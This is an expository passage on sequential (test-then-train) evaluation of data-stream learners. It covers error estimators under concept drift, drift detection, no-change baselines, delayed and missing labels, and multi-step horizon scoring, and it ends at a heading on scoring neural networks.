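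Each case in a typical stream has an input *x*, such as the details of a payment, and a label *y*, such as "fraud" or "genuine". A learner, a forecasting system that keeps updating itself, predicts the label from the input. Computer scientists call the prequential loop test-then-train, and *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) describes it as the most common way to evaluate stream learners. The usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. This loss is cruder than log loss because it penalizes a learner equally for being 51 percent or 99 percent sure of a wrong label.

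Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels, *p*(*y* | *x*). It can be abrupt or gradual, and old conditions can return. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) call a change in the inputs alone virtual drift. For example, a bank may gain many younger customers while a payment with given details remains as likely to be fraudulent as before.

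### The case for scoring in order

A periodic holdout test, unlike cross-validation, keeps the data in time order. The analyst stops at intervals to test the learner on a separate set of current cases, but Haug and colleagues point out that this method can miss short-lived changes between tests. They also describe a scheme that runs several copies of the learner in parallel and randomly assigns each new case to test some copies and train others. This scheme supports ordinary significance tests but takes several times as much computing as test-then-train, which runs a single copy and uses every case for both testing and training.

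Sequential scoring also works without a single true distribution. Dawid notes that it allows practically any dependence over time, and he has a result about what happens when the model is wrong. Let *Rᵢ* be the true distribution of outcome *i* given the past, and let *K* be the extra expected log loss, as before. The best parameter value for the first *n* outcomes is

$$\theta^*_n = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(R_i, P_{\theta,i}).$$

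The best parameter value typically depends on the data that occurred. For example, suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one, but the model gives every day the same chance θ. The best θ is then the average of the true daily chances. Over 100 days, it is 0.44 if 40 of them followed wet days and 0.56 if 60 did. Dawid showed that the gap between the maximum-likelihood estimate and this changing value shrinks to zero, whatever the true distribution.

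A forecaster that did well over the whole record may still predict the next day poorly. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2 every day for a thousand days, then 0.8 for the next thousand. The best constant forecast for the whole record is 0.5, and a plug-in forecaster that uses all the data will estimate roughly the same value. On the next day it loses about 0.19 nats more, on average, than someone who knows the true chance. A plug-in forecaster that uses only the latest 100 days loses about 0.005 nats more. Both use the same model and differ only in how they update it, so their sequential scores compare methods in Giacomini and White's sense, not just models.

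In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) also count updates against the score, which a comparison of models alone would not do. A policy earns one point for each correct prediction and loses points each time it retrains the model, alerts a human or restores an earlier version. If the penalty for retraining equals 50 errors, retraining has to prevent more than 50 errors to be worthwhile. They had predicted that their policy, which chooses among all three responses, would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but in tests on 13 streams it did not dominate them. When the penalty for retraining was small, policies that relied on retraining tended to lead. When it was larger, the new policy beat all three of detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and doing nothing on only four streams, and only within a limited range of penalties.

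The losses also show when performance changed, unless the analyst averages the change away.

### Three ways to average the losses

Let *eᵢ* be the loss on case *i*. The whole-history error is the average of all the losses so far, and the analyst can update it without storing them:

$$P(i) = P(i-1) + \frac{e_i - P(i-1)}{i}.$$

The sliding-window error averages only the latest *w* losses. Once the window is full, the analyst adds the new loss to a running sum and subtracts the one that drops out:

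$$S_w(i) = S_w(i-1) + e_i - e_{i-w}, \qquad P_w(i) = \frac{S_w(i)}{w}.$$

The fading-factor error keeps all the losses but multiplies the old ones by a number α just below 1 at every step. It needs a faded sum of losses and a faded count of cases, both starting at zero:

$$S_\alpha(i) = e_i + \alpha S_\alpha(i-1), \qquad N_\alpha(i) = 1 + \alpha N_\alpha(i-1), \qquad P_\alpha(i) = \frac{S_\alpha(i)}{N_\alpha(i)}.$$

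Suppose a learner gets 10 percent of its first 10,000 cases wrong, and then a change raises its error rate to 40 percent. The expected estimates are:

| Cases since the change | Whole history | 500-case window | Fading factor 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 10.3% | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 11.4% | 40.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 40.0% | 39.8% |

After 500 cases, the learner is making four times as many mistakes as before, but the whole-history error has barely changed. It would reach 25 percent only after 10,000 cases at the new rate. The fading factor responds faster than the window at first because it gives the newest losses the most weight, but it never reduces the weight of old losses to zero.

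Forgetting makes the estimates noisier. Just before the change, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for the whole-history estimate, 1.3 for the window and 1.5 for the fading factor. An estimate with fading factor α is as noisy as a plain average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) cases, which is 399 cases for α = 0.995.

### How soon the estimates reveal a change

The main argument for using these estimators on streams comes from Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*. They first prove that if a learner's error rate approaches the lowest possible rate for the problem, its whole-history error does too. They prove the same for the sliding-window error, given a large enough window, and approximately for the fading-factor error. Before it converges, the whole-history error is pessimistic because it includes the learner's early mistakes.

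These theorems assume that the cases are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, so they can't support using fading factors when the data change, although Gama and colleagues say they do. Their experiments are better evidence for using fading factors in that setting.

The experiment used four artificial streams, each with an abrupt change, which came after 128,000 cases in the LED stream and after 32,000 in the others. The learner was the Very Fast Decision Tree, which grows a decision tree one case at a time. One version predicts the most common label in each branch, and the other can also use naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats the inputs as independent given the label. There were ten runs for each of the eight combinations of stream and version.

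To detect the change, they applied the Page–Hinkley test to each error estimate. Let *xₜ* be the estimate after case *t* and *x̄ₜ* the average of the estimates so far. The test adds up

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \bar x_t - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when *m* has risen more than λ above its lowest value. Gama and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and λ to 100. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

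| Stream and tree | Whole history | Factor 0.997 | Window 1,000 | Factor 0.999 | Window 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, common label | missed | 2,155 | 2,542 | 4,279 | 3,484 |
| LED, naive Bayes | missed | 486 | 725 | 872 | 1,146 |
| Random RBF, common label | missed | 3,632 | 3,765 | 6,474 (one run missed) | 4,631 |
| Random RBF, naive Bayes | missed | 1,416 | 1,617 | 2,454 | 2,397 |
| Random tree, common label | missed | 911 | 1,157 | 1,676 | 1,866 |
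| Random tree, naive Bayes | missed | 800 | 1,054 | 1,481 | 1,718 |
| Waveform, common label | missed | 1,456 | 1,637 | 2,678 | 2,491 |
| Waveform, naive Bayes | 19,698 | 836 | 1,069 | 1,420 | 1,622 |

The test missed the change in seven of the eight settings when run on the whole-history error. The worked example helps explain why. With δ at 0.1, the test accumulates no evidence until the estimate is 10 percentage points above its own running average. If the 40 percent error rate continued, the test would raise an alarm after about 500 cases on the raw losses, about 1,000 with a factor of 0.997, about 1,200 with a window of 1,000, and about 21,000 with the whole history. The test already adds up evidence over time, so smoothing the losses first mostly delays the alarm.

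Gama and colleagues conclude that fading factors detect changes faster than windows, but the factors in their comparison also had shorter memories. A factor of 0.997 is as noisy as a window of about 670 cases, so comparing it with a window of 1,000 isn't fair. A factor of 0.999 corresponds almost exactly to a window of 2,000, and it detected changes faster than that window in four settings and more slowly in four. The clearer advantage of a fading factor is that it requires storing only two numbers, while a window requires storing every loss in it.

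The test can also be run on the ratio of a short-memory estimate to a long-memory one. On the LED stream with naive Bayes, this cut the detection delay from 486 cases to 264. But the fastest version with fading factors missed the change in six of the 80 runs, and the fastest version with windows raised false alarms in 15.

### Comparing two learners on a changing stream

For learners A and B with cumulative losses *S*ᴬ and *S*ᴮ, Gama and colleagues use the log-ratio

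$$Q_i = \ln\frac{S^A_i}{S^B_i}.$$

Two forecasters, A and B, can be compared by the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's accumulated loss to B's. It is zero if the losses are equal and 0.69 if A has lost twice as much as B. For two neural networks forecasting electricity demand, its sign never changed when losses were accumulated over the whole history. With a window of 250 cases or a fading factor of 0.995, it showed the networks' relative performance changing over time.

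For right-or-wrong predictions they also use McNemar's test, which ignores cases that both learners got right or both got wrong. If A alone was wrong on *a* cases and B alone on *b*, the statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*), and a value above 6.635 is significant at the 1 percent level. Suppose that in 10,000 cases A alone was wrong on 600 and B alone on 400. The statistic is 40, strongly in favour of B. Suppose the data then change, and in the next 2,000 cases A alone is wrong on 80 and B alone on 120. The statistic for the whole record is still 21 in favour of B, but for the latest 2,000 cases it is 8 in favour of A.

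Gama and colleagues saw the same inertia when they compared a standard naive Bayes learner with one that restarted whenever it detected drift. Once the whole-history statistic had passed the threshold, it never fell back below it. Windows and fading factors fixed this, but different fading factors led to different conclusions about when the difference was significant. Forgetting old cases also doesn't address the false alarms that come from repeated checking.

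An analyst should therefore choose the window before seeing the results, based on how soon a change would matter to the user. Reporting results for more than one window also helps. If forecaster B leads over 10,000 cases but forecaster A leads over the latest 2,000, the disagreement is a reason to look for a change.

### Will a good record survive the next change?

Dawid describes the basic idea of prequential analysis as using past predictive performance to assess future performance. Concept drift threatens that idea because the learner that did best under the old conditions may do badly under the new ones.

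Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, show how easily the ranking can change. They generated streams of 5,000 cases in which the probabilities drifted at different speeds, and scored three related learners by test-then-train. Naive Bayes was the simplest. A1DE also lets each input depend on one other input, and A2DE on two others. The more complex learners can represent more patterns but must estimate many more probabilities. Each learner trained on a sliding window of recent cases, and the table gives its error rate with the best of three window lengths.

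| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Slow | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A different learner performs best at each speed of drift. The best window for naive Bayes was 20 cases under fast drift and 50 under medium drift. Someone who chose A2DE after a long period of little drift would have the worst of the three learners if the drift then sped up.

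No scoring method can remove the risk that a stream will change in a new way, since the old data may contain no sign of what comes next. But a sequential record does include the errors a learner made while adjusting to earlier changes. If the learner recovered from five changes within a few hundred cases each time, that is decent evidence about how it will handle a sixth change of a similar kind. Shuffling the cases before testing would destroy this evidence.

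The analyst can also make the choice of learner part of the forecasting system. One of Dawid's examples always uses the model with the best record so far, and methods for switching between models, such as the switch distribution, choose more carefully. The sequential score then includes the errors caused by poor choices. By contrast, the table uses the window lengths that turned out best in hindsight, so its error rates are somewhat lower than a learner could have counted on beforehand.

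### Repeating the last label

For years, the Electricity data set was perhaps the most popular test of stream learners. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales in Australia, and learners must predict whether the electricity price will be up or down relative to its average over the last 24 hours. Always predicting "down" is right 58 percent of the time, but repeating the last label raises that to 85.3 percent because prices tend to stay high or low for hours.

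*Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) lists 18 published accuracies on this data set. Only six beat this no-change baseline, and one of those was measured on only part of the data. In two other popular data sets, consecutive labels match 95 percent of the time (forest cover) and 99 percent of the time (network intrusions). *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) had already reported that a naive classifier using only the dependence between consecutive labels outperformed many of the best learners of the time.

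This is an embarrassing result for the learners, but it isn't really an objection to sequential scoring. Repeating the last label is a legitimate forecasting system, and test-then-train correctly ranks it above most of the others. The researchers had left it out of the comparison. Žliobaitė and colleagues propose a measure that puts it back in:

$$\kappa_{\text{per}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{per}}}{1 - p_{\text{per}}},$$

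where *p* is the learner's accuracy and *p*ₚₑᵣ is the baseline's. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), naive Bayes with a drift detector gets 81.23 percent on the Electricity data, which gives a κₚₑᵣ of −0.28. The more common kappa statistic compares a learner with random guesses that have the same mix of labels. If that mix is the true one, this learner's kappa is about 0.61, which looks respectable.

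The dependence does more harm when researchers use accuracy to judge drift detectors. Many learners restart after an alarm. A learner that restarts constantly learns only from the last few cases, so its predictions come close to repeating the last label. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) demonstrates this with a learner that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last restart. Without alarms it is right 58 percent of the time, and its accuracy rises with the number of random alarms.

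Žliobaitė and colleagues shuffled the inputs within each class while keeping the labels in order, which removes the drift but keeps the dependence between successive labels. Random alarms still raised accuracy. When they shuffled the cases completely, which removes the dependence too, random alarms lowered accuracy. So when successive labels in a stream are dependent, higher accuracy is not evidence that a detector has found real changes.

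One remedy is to let the learner use the last label too. Žliobaitė and colleagues either add recent labels to the inputs or multiply the learner's probability for each label by

$$\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{t-1})}{p(y_t)}$$

and rescale. Suppose a learner gives "up" a probability of 0.4 on the Electricity data, and the last label was "up". From the figures above, "up" follows "up" about 82 percent of the time, although only 42 percent of all labels are "up". The correction raises the learner's 0.4 to about 0.81. Both methods greatly improved the learners on the Electricity and forest data, but the results were still only close to the no-change baseline or slightly above it. The baseline itself needs the last label in time for the next prediction, so it isn't available when labels arrive late.

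Some of the temporal dependence in benchmark data may come from how the data were processed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* found that repeating the last label is right 43 percent of the time on the original version of a data set of poker hands, about what one would expect from independent deals, but 75 percent of the time on a widely used processed version. Artificial streams often have too little dependence. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks lack the temporal dependence needed to test learners designed for it, and builds its own streams. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) offers a generator that lets researchers vary the strength of the dependence separately from the drift.

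### Learners that adapt before the alarm

When a learner adapts well to a change in the data, anyone watching its errors can miss the change. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Blind Spot Paradox* with an Adaptive Random Forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each label. The program replaces the trees one by one when they seem out of date. An outside monitor adds up the forest's excess errors, much as the Page–Hinkley test does.

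If the error rate jumps by Δ, the monitor's evidence grows by about Δ − δ per case and takes roughly λ/(Δ − δ) cases to reach the threshold λ. With a jump of 0.5, a δ of 0.01 and a λ of 25, this takes about 51 cases. If the forest recovers within 30 cases, the evidence peaks at about 15, below the threshold, and then falls. In the experiments, the monitor missed 8 percent of changes when the jump was about 0.33 but 96 percent when it was 0.50, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change. An average over a sliding window could show a jump of 0.02 when the true jump was 0.50.

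Whether this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A user who only wants correct labels loses little. A bank's fraud team may want to know that criminals have changed their methods, even if the software has already adapted. Minato and colleagues found that ADWIN, a detector that compares the older and newer parts of a window, missed fewer than 5 percent of changes with jumps above 0.30 when it checked after every case. The team could also monitor the errors of a frozen copy of the learner, where adaptation can't hide the change.

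The choice of learner can also determine which detector scores best. Iovine and colleagues tested three detectors on the same gradually changing stream, using a score that is higher for quick detection, few false alarms and few missed changes. With a naive Bayes learner, the detector DDM came first with 29.6, against 14.2 for CUSUM. With a Hoeffding tree, CUSUM scored 40.4 and DDM only 1.1. They recommend first comparing detectors on the errors of one simple, reproducible learner that keeps only a fixed number of recent cases, and then varying the learner deliberately. This makes the comparison fairer, but a bank that uses a random forest still needs to know which detector works with that learner.

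Published accuracies vary a lot too. Haug and colleagues found five papers that tested the same type of decision tree, and the papers' results on the forest data differed by up to 13.51 percentage points. That gap could easily be larger than the improvement reported for a new method. Along with the score, researchers therefore need to report the window or fading factor, the order of the data and the learner's settings.

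In 2026, test-then-train remains a standard way to score predictions on streams, but researchers have become more careful about using those scores to judge drift detectors. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality* (2026) notes that researchers often judge detectors by accuracy because nobody knows the true dates of the changes in real data. Pfahringer (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, avoids this problem by inserting changes into real data at known times, for example by swapping labels or shuffling the input columns. The framework compares 14 detectors on seven data sets, and it tunes each detector's settings on the other data sets before testing it. The inputs are then realistic and the dates are certain, but the researcher still has to invent the changes, and swapped labels are unlikely to resemble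 the changes that fraudsters cause in real data.

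## Late outcomes, missing outcomes and longer horizons

In the basic sequential loop, each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Many real outcomes take longer. A bank may need weeks to learn that a card payment was fraudulent. Until then, it can't score its forecast for that payment or use the outcome to judge the millions of payments that follow. Some outcomes never arrive. A forecast for a day next month always involves a delay, because its outcome can't be known before that day.

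### A queue for late labels

The usual remedy is a queue of cases that are waiting for their labels, which Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, set out formally:

1. When a case arrives, the learner predicts its label, using only labels that have already arrived.
2. The program stores the inputs, the prediction and the time in the queue.
3. When the label arrives, the program scores the stored prediction.
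4. The learner trains on the case, and the program removes it from the queue.

Only the stored prediction counts, even if the updated learner would now predict something else.

Suppose a shop posts one parcel each morning and uses Laplace's rule to forecast whether it will arrive safely (1) or get lost (0). The shop learns the outcome in the evening two days later. The outcomes match the first five coin tosses in the earlier example.

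| Parcel | Labels the forecast may use | Probability of a 1 | Outcome | Label arrives | Loss | Loss with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | day 3 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | none | 1/2 | 1 | day 4 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| 3 | none | 1/2 | 0 | day 5 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 4 | parcel 1 | 2/3 | 1 | day 6 | 0.405 | 0.511 |
| 5 | parcels 1 and 2 | 3/4 | 1 | day 7 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| Total | | | | | 2.773 | 3.401 |

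At the end of day 5, the shop can score only the first three forecasts. The delay happened to lower the total log loss, because the shop was not yet confident when parcel 3 got lost. If parcel 4 had got lost instead, the delayed total would have been 3.466, while the total without delay would still have been 3.401. So with late labels, the order of the outcomes affects even a Bayesian forecaster's log loss, and the total no longer equals minus the log marginal likelihood. If the prior is right, delay cannot lower the expected log loss.

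The label of parcel 3 arrives on the evening of day 5, so the forecast on day 6 is the first that may use it. This rule is easy to break when replaying stored data, because the file contains every label from the start. The rule also covers tuning, calibration and baselines. The no-change baseline, for example, has to repeat the latest label that has arrived, not the label of the previous case.

Scoring is harder when the delay depends on the outcome. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) studies a French bank's forecasts of whether a newly added payee account would receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days. The bank usually identifies fraudulent accounts within a few days, but it labels the rest as genuine only after 30. All the labelled accounts from the past month are therefore fraudulent, and an average over the labels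 known so far would not measure false alarms in that month. The bank can avoid this by scoring each month's forecasts together, once it has all their labels.

### What delay costs

Awad and Sengar tested 15 learners on six real data streams, delaying the outcomes by 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent of the stream's length. They scored each learner by the G-mean, the square root of the product of its accuracy on each class. On the forest data, several learners lost more than half of their G-mean at the longest delay, about 5,800 cases. On a stream of credit applications, delay made almost no difference.

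On the Electricity data, a delay of 45 half-hours caused most of the drop in performance, and longer delays added little. This fits the strong dependence between neighbouring labels in those data, since even a short delay makes the last known label much less useful. The number of changes in a stream was a poor predictor of how much delay affected performance. A drift detector raised 74 alarms on a stream of insect recordings, where delay hardly mattered, but only 45 on the forest data, where it mattered more.

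They also tested re-evaluation, in which the learner predicts every waiting case again after each hundred new labels. Scoring the last of these predictions instead of the first raised G-mean by up to 0.25 on the forest data, recovering much of the loss. On the credit applications, G-mean changed by no more than 0.01. They mainly wanted to know whether learners also benefit from oversampling, which adds copies or artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. On the real streams, oversampling clearly increased the gain from re-evaluation in only one of nine pairings.

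A revised prediction is a legitimate forecast, because its outcome is still unknown, but it is easier to make than the first one. On the artificial streams, the revised scores hardly varied with the length of the delay, since the last revision came at most a hundred labels before the outcome. A traveller can use an updated forecast of a flight's arrival, but a bank has to decide about a payment when the customer makes it. Amekoe and colleagues consider repeated predictions infeasible for fraud detection and online credit scoring, and they score only the first prediction. Anyone who reports revised scores should also report the first ones.

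Their own evidence on delay comes from artificial streams of a million cases, with average delays of up to 70,000 cases. Delay slowed the learners' recovery after a change and lowered their scores, though very little when the change was mild. At every delay, models retrained in batches usually did at least as well as learners updated one case at a time.

The fraud data include no run without delay, so they can't show what effect the delay had. They do show that learners trained on each fraud within days did worse than a batch model that waited for a whole month of labels. Forecasts were scored on how well they ranked fraudulent accounts above genuine ones, with random ranking scoring about 0.1. The best case-by-case learner averaged 14.2 over eight months, while a batch model retrained each month on the latest three months of data averaged 23.4. With about one fraud per thousand accounts,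 having more examples seems to have mattered more than having fresh ones. A batch model that was never retrained scored 19.9, slightly more than the 19.2 of one retrained on a single month of data.

### Labels that never arrive

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default. The lender uses a model to reject 150 applicants, 70 of whom would have defaulted, and 30 of the 850 accepted applicants default. The model's recall, the share of would-be defaulters it identified, is 70 percent. But the lender observes only the 30 defaults that the model missed, so the recall calculated from known outcomes is zero.

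Other scores make the model look better than it is. It misclassifies 30 of the 850 accepted applicants, or 3.5 percent. Over all applicants it misclassifies 110, or 11 percent, because it also refused 80 people who would have repaid. If it gives each group its true default rate, its average log loss is 0.15 nats on the accepted applicants and 0.23 on everyone. The model accepted the applicants who were easier to predict, so more data on accepted applicants won't correct this. A rival with much better forecasts for the refused applicants would score no better on this record.

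The lender can learn more by granting a random tenth of the loans it would otherwise refuse. Of these 15 audited applicants, about 7 will default. Each represents ten applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, so counting each one ten times gives the correct recall, 70/100. Adding them to the known labels without this weighting would give 7/37, or 19 percent. The method is called inverse-propensity weighting, and its estimates are noisy. If 5 or 9 of the 15 defaulted, the estimate would be 63 or 75 percent.

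### Filling the gaps with probabilities

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, propose splitting each unlabelled case between the possible outcomes according to their calibrated probabilities until its label arrives. Suppose a model clears a payment and the calibrated probability of fraud is 0.2. The program adds 0.2 to the count of missed frauds and 0.8 to the count of correctly cleared payments. If the label "genuine" arrives later, the program removes both fractions and adds 1 to the count of correctly cleared payments. If no label arrives, the fractions stay, and a fading factor gradually reduces their weight, as it does for all other cases.

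The probabilities come from a calibration step that compares the model's earlier scores with the labels that have arrived. The program has to store the fractions it added, because the calibration will have changed by the time it removes them.

For each count, the error of this interim estimate is the weighted sum of the differences between the true labels and the probabilities used in their place. These differences cancel on average if the probabilities are calibrated and if, among cases with the same score, the chance of getting a label doesn't depend on the outcome. Without the lender's audits, the calibration step would get no labels from refused applicants, and nobody could check the probabilities where they matter most.

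Using a model's own probabilities to grade it can mislead. On a stream of 284,807 card payments, Prati and de Faria first used the model's raw scores in place of the true outcomes. They estimated an F₁ (a combined measure of recall and precision that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.947, but the true value was 0.012. The model had flagged nearly a quarter of the payments, almost all of them genuine, and the estimate treated these as correctly detected frauds because their scores were high. When they used calibrated probabilities instead, the estimate was 0.011.

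They tested the calibrated version on that stream, on a simulated credit stream, and on a stream of 148,517 network connections, some of which were attacks. In most tests, every cleared case got a label, but only a random tenth of the flagged cases did. On the two real streams, they simulated the missing labels and the delays. The table gives the average error in estimated recall, in percentage points.

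| Stream | Labels | Known labels only | Weighted audits | Interim estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | audits, no delay | −43.4 | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| Simulated credit | all labels arrive, bad cases later | −0.3 | not tested | +5.5 |
| Simulated credit | audits, bad cases later | −43.8 | not tested | +9.4 |
| Card payments | audits, no delay | −42.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Card payments | audits, average delay of 300 | −41.6 | −0.4 | −14.0 |
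| Network connections | audits, no delay | −23.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network connections | audits, average delay of 300 | −24.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The interim estimate removed most of the error when labels were missing, but it increased the error when all labels eventually arrived and bad cases took longer. In the second case, the known labels gave a fair, slightly old sample of the bad cases, so there was little to correct.

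It also made the estimate of precision, the share of flagged cases that really are attacks, less accurate on the network data. The interim estimate was 8.9 points too low, while the estimate from known labels alone was almost exactly right, because a random tenth of the flagged cases is a fair sample of them. In one run that the researchers examined, the stand-ins gave flagged connections an average attack probability of 0.86, while the true share of attacks among them was 0.96.

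Weighting the audits looks better on both real streams. Prati and de Faria point out that they knew the exact audit probability only because they simulated the audits, but a lender that picks its audits by lottery would also know it. The interim estimate is more attractive when audits are few or the memory is short. On the simulated stream, the weighted estimates varied about five times as much from run to run, and on the card payments they became very noisy when a fading factor left the equivalent of fewer than two frauds in memory.

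An interim estimate uses forecasts in place of some outcomes, so it is better to treat it as a forecast of the score than as the score itself.

### Does the best one-step forecaster win at ten steps?

Someone planning a week ahead may object that one-step scores don't test the forecasts they need. The standard reply is that the one-step forecasts after every possible history determine the whole joint distribution. By the chain rule, the one-step log losses along a path also add up to the joint forecast's log loss for that path, so scoring the one-step forecasts also scores the joint forecast. If one of the candidates is the true distribution, its forecasts are right at every horizon, and one-step scores will tend to favour it.

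But a forecast of the whole path is different from a forecast of its last day. In the earlier run of 4s, the autoregressive and independent forecasters issued identical one-step forecasts, so their losses on any two-day path within the run are also identical. However, for the day after tomorrow alone, the autoregressive forecaster predicts *N*(1, 1.25) and the independent one predicts *N*(2, 1). If that day's value is another 4, they lose 4.63 and 2.92 nats respectively. The two-step forecast depends on what each forecaster would predict after every possible value for tomorrow, whereas the one-step record contains only their predictions after the value that occurred.

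With wrong models, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a river's level changes slowly, but the gauge is noisy. Scale the readings to mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correlation between readings *k* days apart be (5/9) × 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.5 for neighbouring days. Two forecasters each multiply the latest reading by a fixed coefficient for every day ahead. Their mean squared errors are:

| Days ahead | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 0.85 |
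|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first coefficient is the best possible for predicting tomorrow because it discounts the gauge's noise, but it also makes the forecasts lose information about the river's level far too quickly. Neither model separates the level from the noise, and one that did so correctly would forecast better than both at every horizon.

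One-step-ahead losses other than log loss also don't generally add up to the loss for a longer horizon. For example, a reservoir manager may care only whether the week's total rainfall passes a limit, and the Brier score for that event isn't the sum of seven daily Brier scores. The true distribution would still do best on average under either score, but the two scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently.

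### Scoring at the horizon that matters

The direct solution is to forecast *h* days ahead every day and score each forecast when its outcome arrives, using the same queue as for late labels. Moran, Trangucci and Madsen (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models*, did a version of this with simulated weekly case counts. They fitted three models to 208 weeks of data and computed log scores at horizons of up to 52 weeks. When infected people differed little in how much they spread the disease, a standard model and a richer one that allowed for such differences forecast almost equally well, even at long horizons. In the setting least favourable to the standard model, the richer model assigned the actual counts 3.6 to 13.2 times as much probability, a lead of 1.3 to 2.6 nats. This lead is expected, because the data were generated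 from the richer model.

Moran and colleagues could average each horizon's scores over 200 independent data sets. A real forecaster has only one history, and forecasts made within it overlap. Suppose a price moves by an independent random amount each day, and the forecast for a week ahead is today's price. Each error is the sum of seven daily moves, and errors on consecutive days share six of them. The average of many such errors therefore has about seven times the variance it would have if the errors were independent, so a year of daily forecasts gives about as much information about the average error as 52 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the overlap and tested the average error at the 5 percent level would reject a perfect forecaster about 46 percent of the time.

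The analyst can allow for these correlations in the standard error, as in a Diebold–Mariano test, or split the forecasts into seven series, one for each day of the week. Within a series, each outcome arrives by the time the next forecast is due, so the one-step theory applies. Vovk notes that splitting the forecasts this way extends the strong law of large numbers to any fixed horizon. The seven series still depend on one another, so together they don't provide seven times the evidence of one.

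One-step scores provide many more nearly independent tests than scores at longer horizons, and they are more sensitive when the model is roughly right. A planner who suspects that every candidate model is wrong has more reason to use scores at the horizon of interest, even though they are noisier.

### Betting on revised forecasts

A sceptic who bets on week-ahead forecasts has several bets open at once. A judge who stops the test before they settle must still value them, because leaving out a bet that is going badly would exaggerate the evidence against the forecaster. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk values them at the forecaster's latest prices.

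Each day the forecaster announces a joint distribution for the next *K* outcomes. This sets a price for a ticket on every possible sequence, and the sceptic buys or sells as many as he likes. The next day the forecaster announces a revised distribution, and the sceptic closes all his positions at the new prices and may take new ones. If Monday's forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain on Wednesday and Tuesday's raises it to 50 percent, a ticket on Wednesday's rain bought for 0.30 on Monday sells for 0.50 on Tuesday. The sceptic gains 0.20 before anyone knows whether it will rain.

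If the forecasts are right, today's price is the expected value of tomorrow's, so nobody can profit systematically from the revisions. A sluggish forecaster, who tends to follow one increase with another, can lose heavily to a sceptic who buys after each increase and sells a day later. Outside information can explain any single revision, so the sceptic can't profit without risk. But he can sometimes gain a lot while risking very little, and that counts as evidence against the forecasts.

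Vovk also shows that one-step testing is enough if the forecaster learns nothing except the recorded outcomes and revises by Bayes' theorem. The old forecast and the new outcome then determine the new forecast, so every bet on a longer horizon is equivalent to a series of one-step bets. A statistical model running on its own data meets these conditions, but the Met Office doesn't, because satellite data can change its forecast for Friday in ways that no earlier forecast specified.

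The protocol requires a joint forecast, which for a week of rain or no rain must assign probabilities to 128 possible sequences. Weather apps give only seven separate chances of rain. Vovk says separate probabilities would be easier to test, but they leave out how the days depend on one another.

He also proves a guarantee for people who act on such forecasts. Suppose someone makes *N* decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next *K* outcomes, and always chooses the option with the smallest expected loss under the current forecast. Then either a sceptic can turn 1 unit into at least 20 by betting against the forecasts, or the total loss exceeds that of any alternative strategy by less than

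$$2\sqrt{KN\ln 20}.$$

Over ten years of daily decisions, this is about 0.06 per decision for forecasts one day ahead and 0.15 for forecasts a week ahead. No guarantee can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee becomes useless if the horizon is as long as the record. Suppose every day's decision is a guess about the same final day, which has a 40 percent chance of rain. The best strategy is to guess "dry" each time. If it rains, that strategy was wrong every day, and someone who always guessed "rain" has a perfect record.

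## Scoring neural networks and language models sequentially

Training a large neural network, which means adjusting its thousands or billions of weights to fit data, can take days. Exact sequential scoring requires retraining the network after every observation. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 labelled training examples, so scoring a network on it this way would require 50,000 training runs, which would take almost a year at an average of ten minutes each. Researchers therefore approximate the total score by retraining only occasionally or by continuing to train the same network as data arrive.

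### Scoring in blocks

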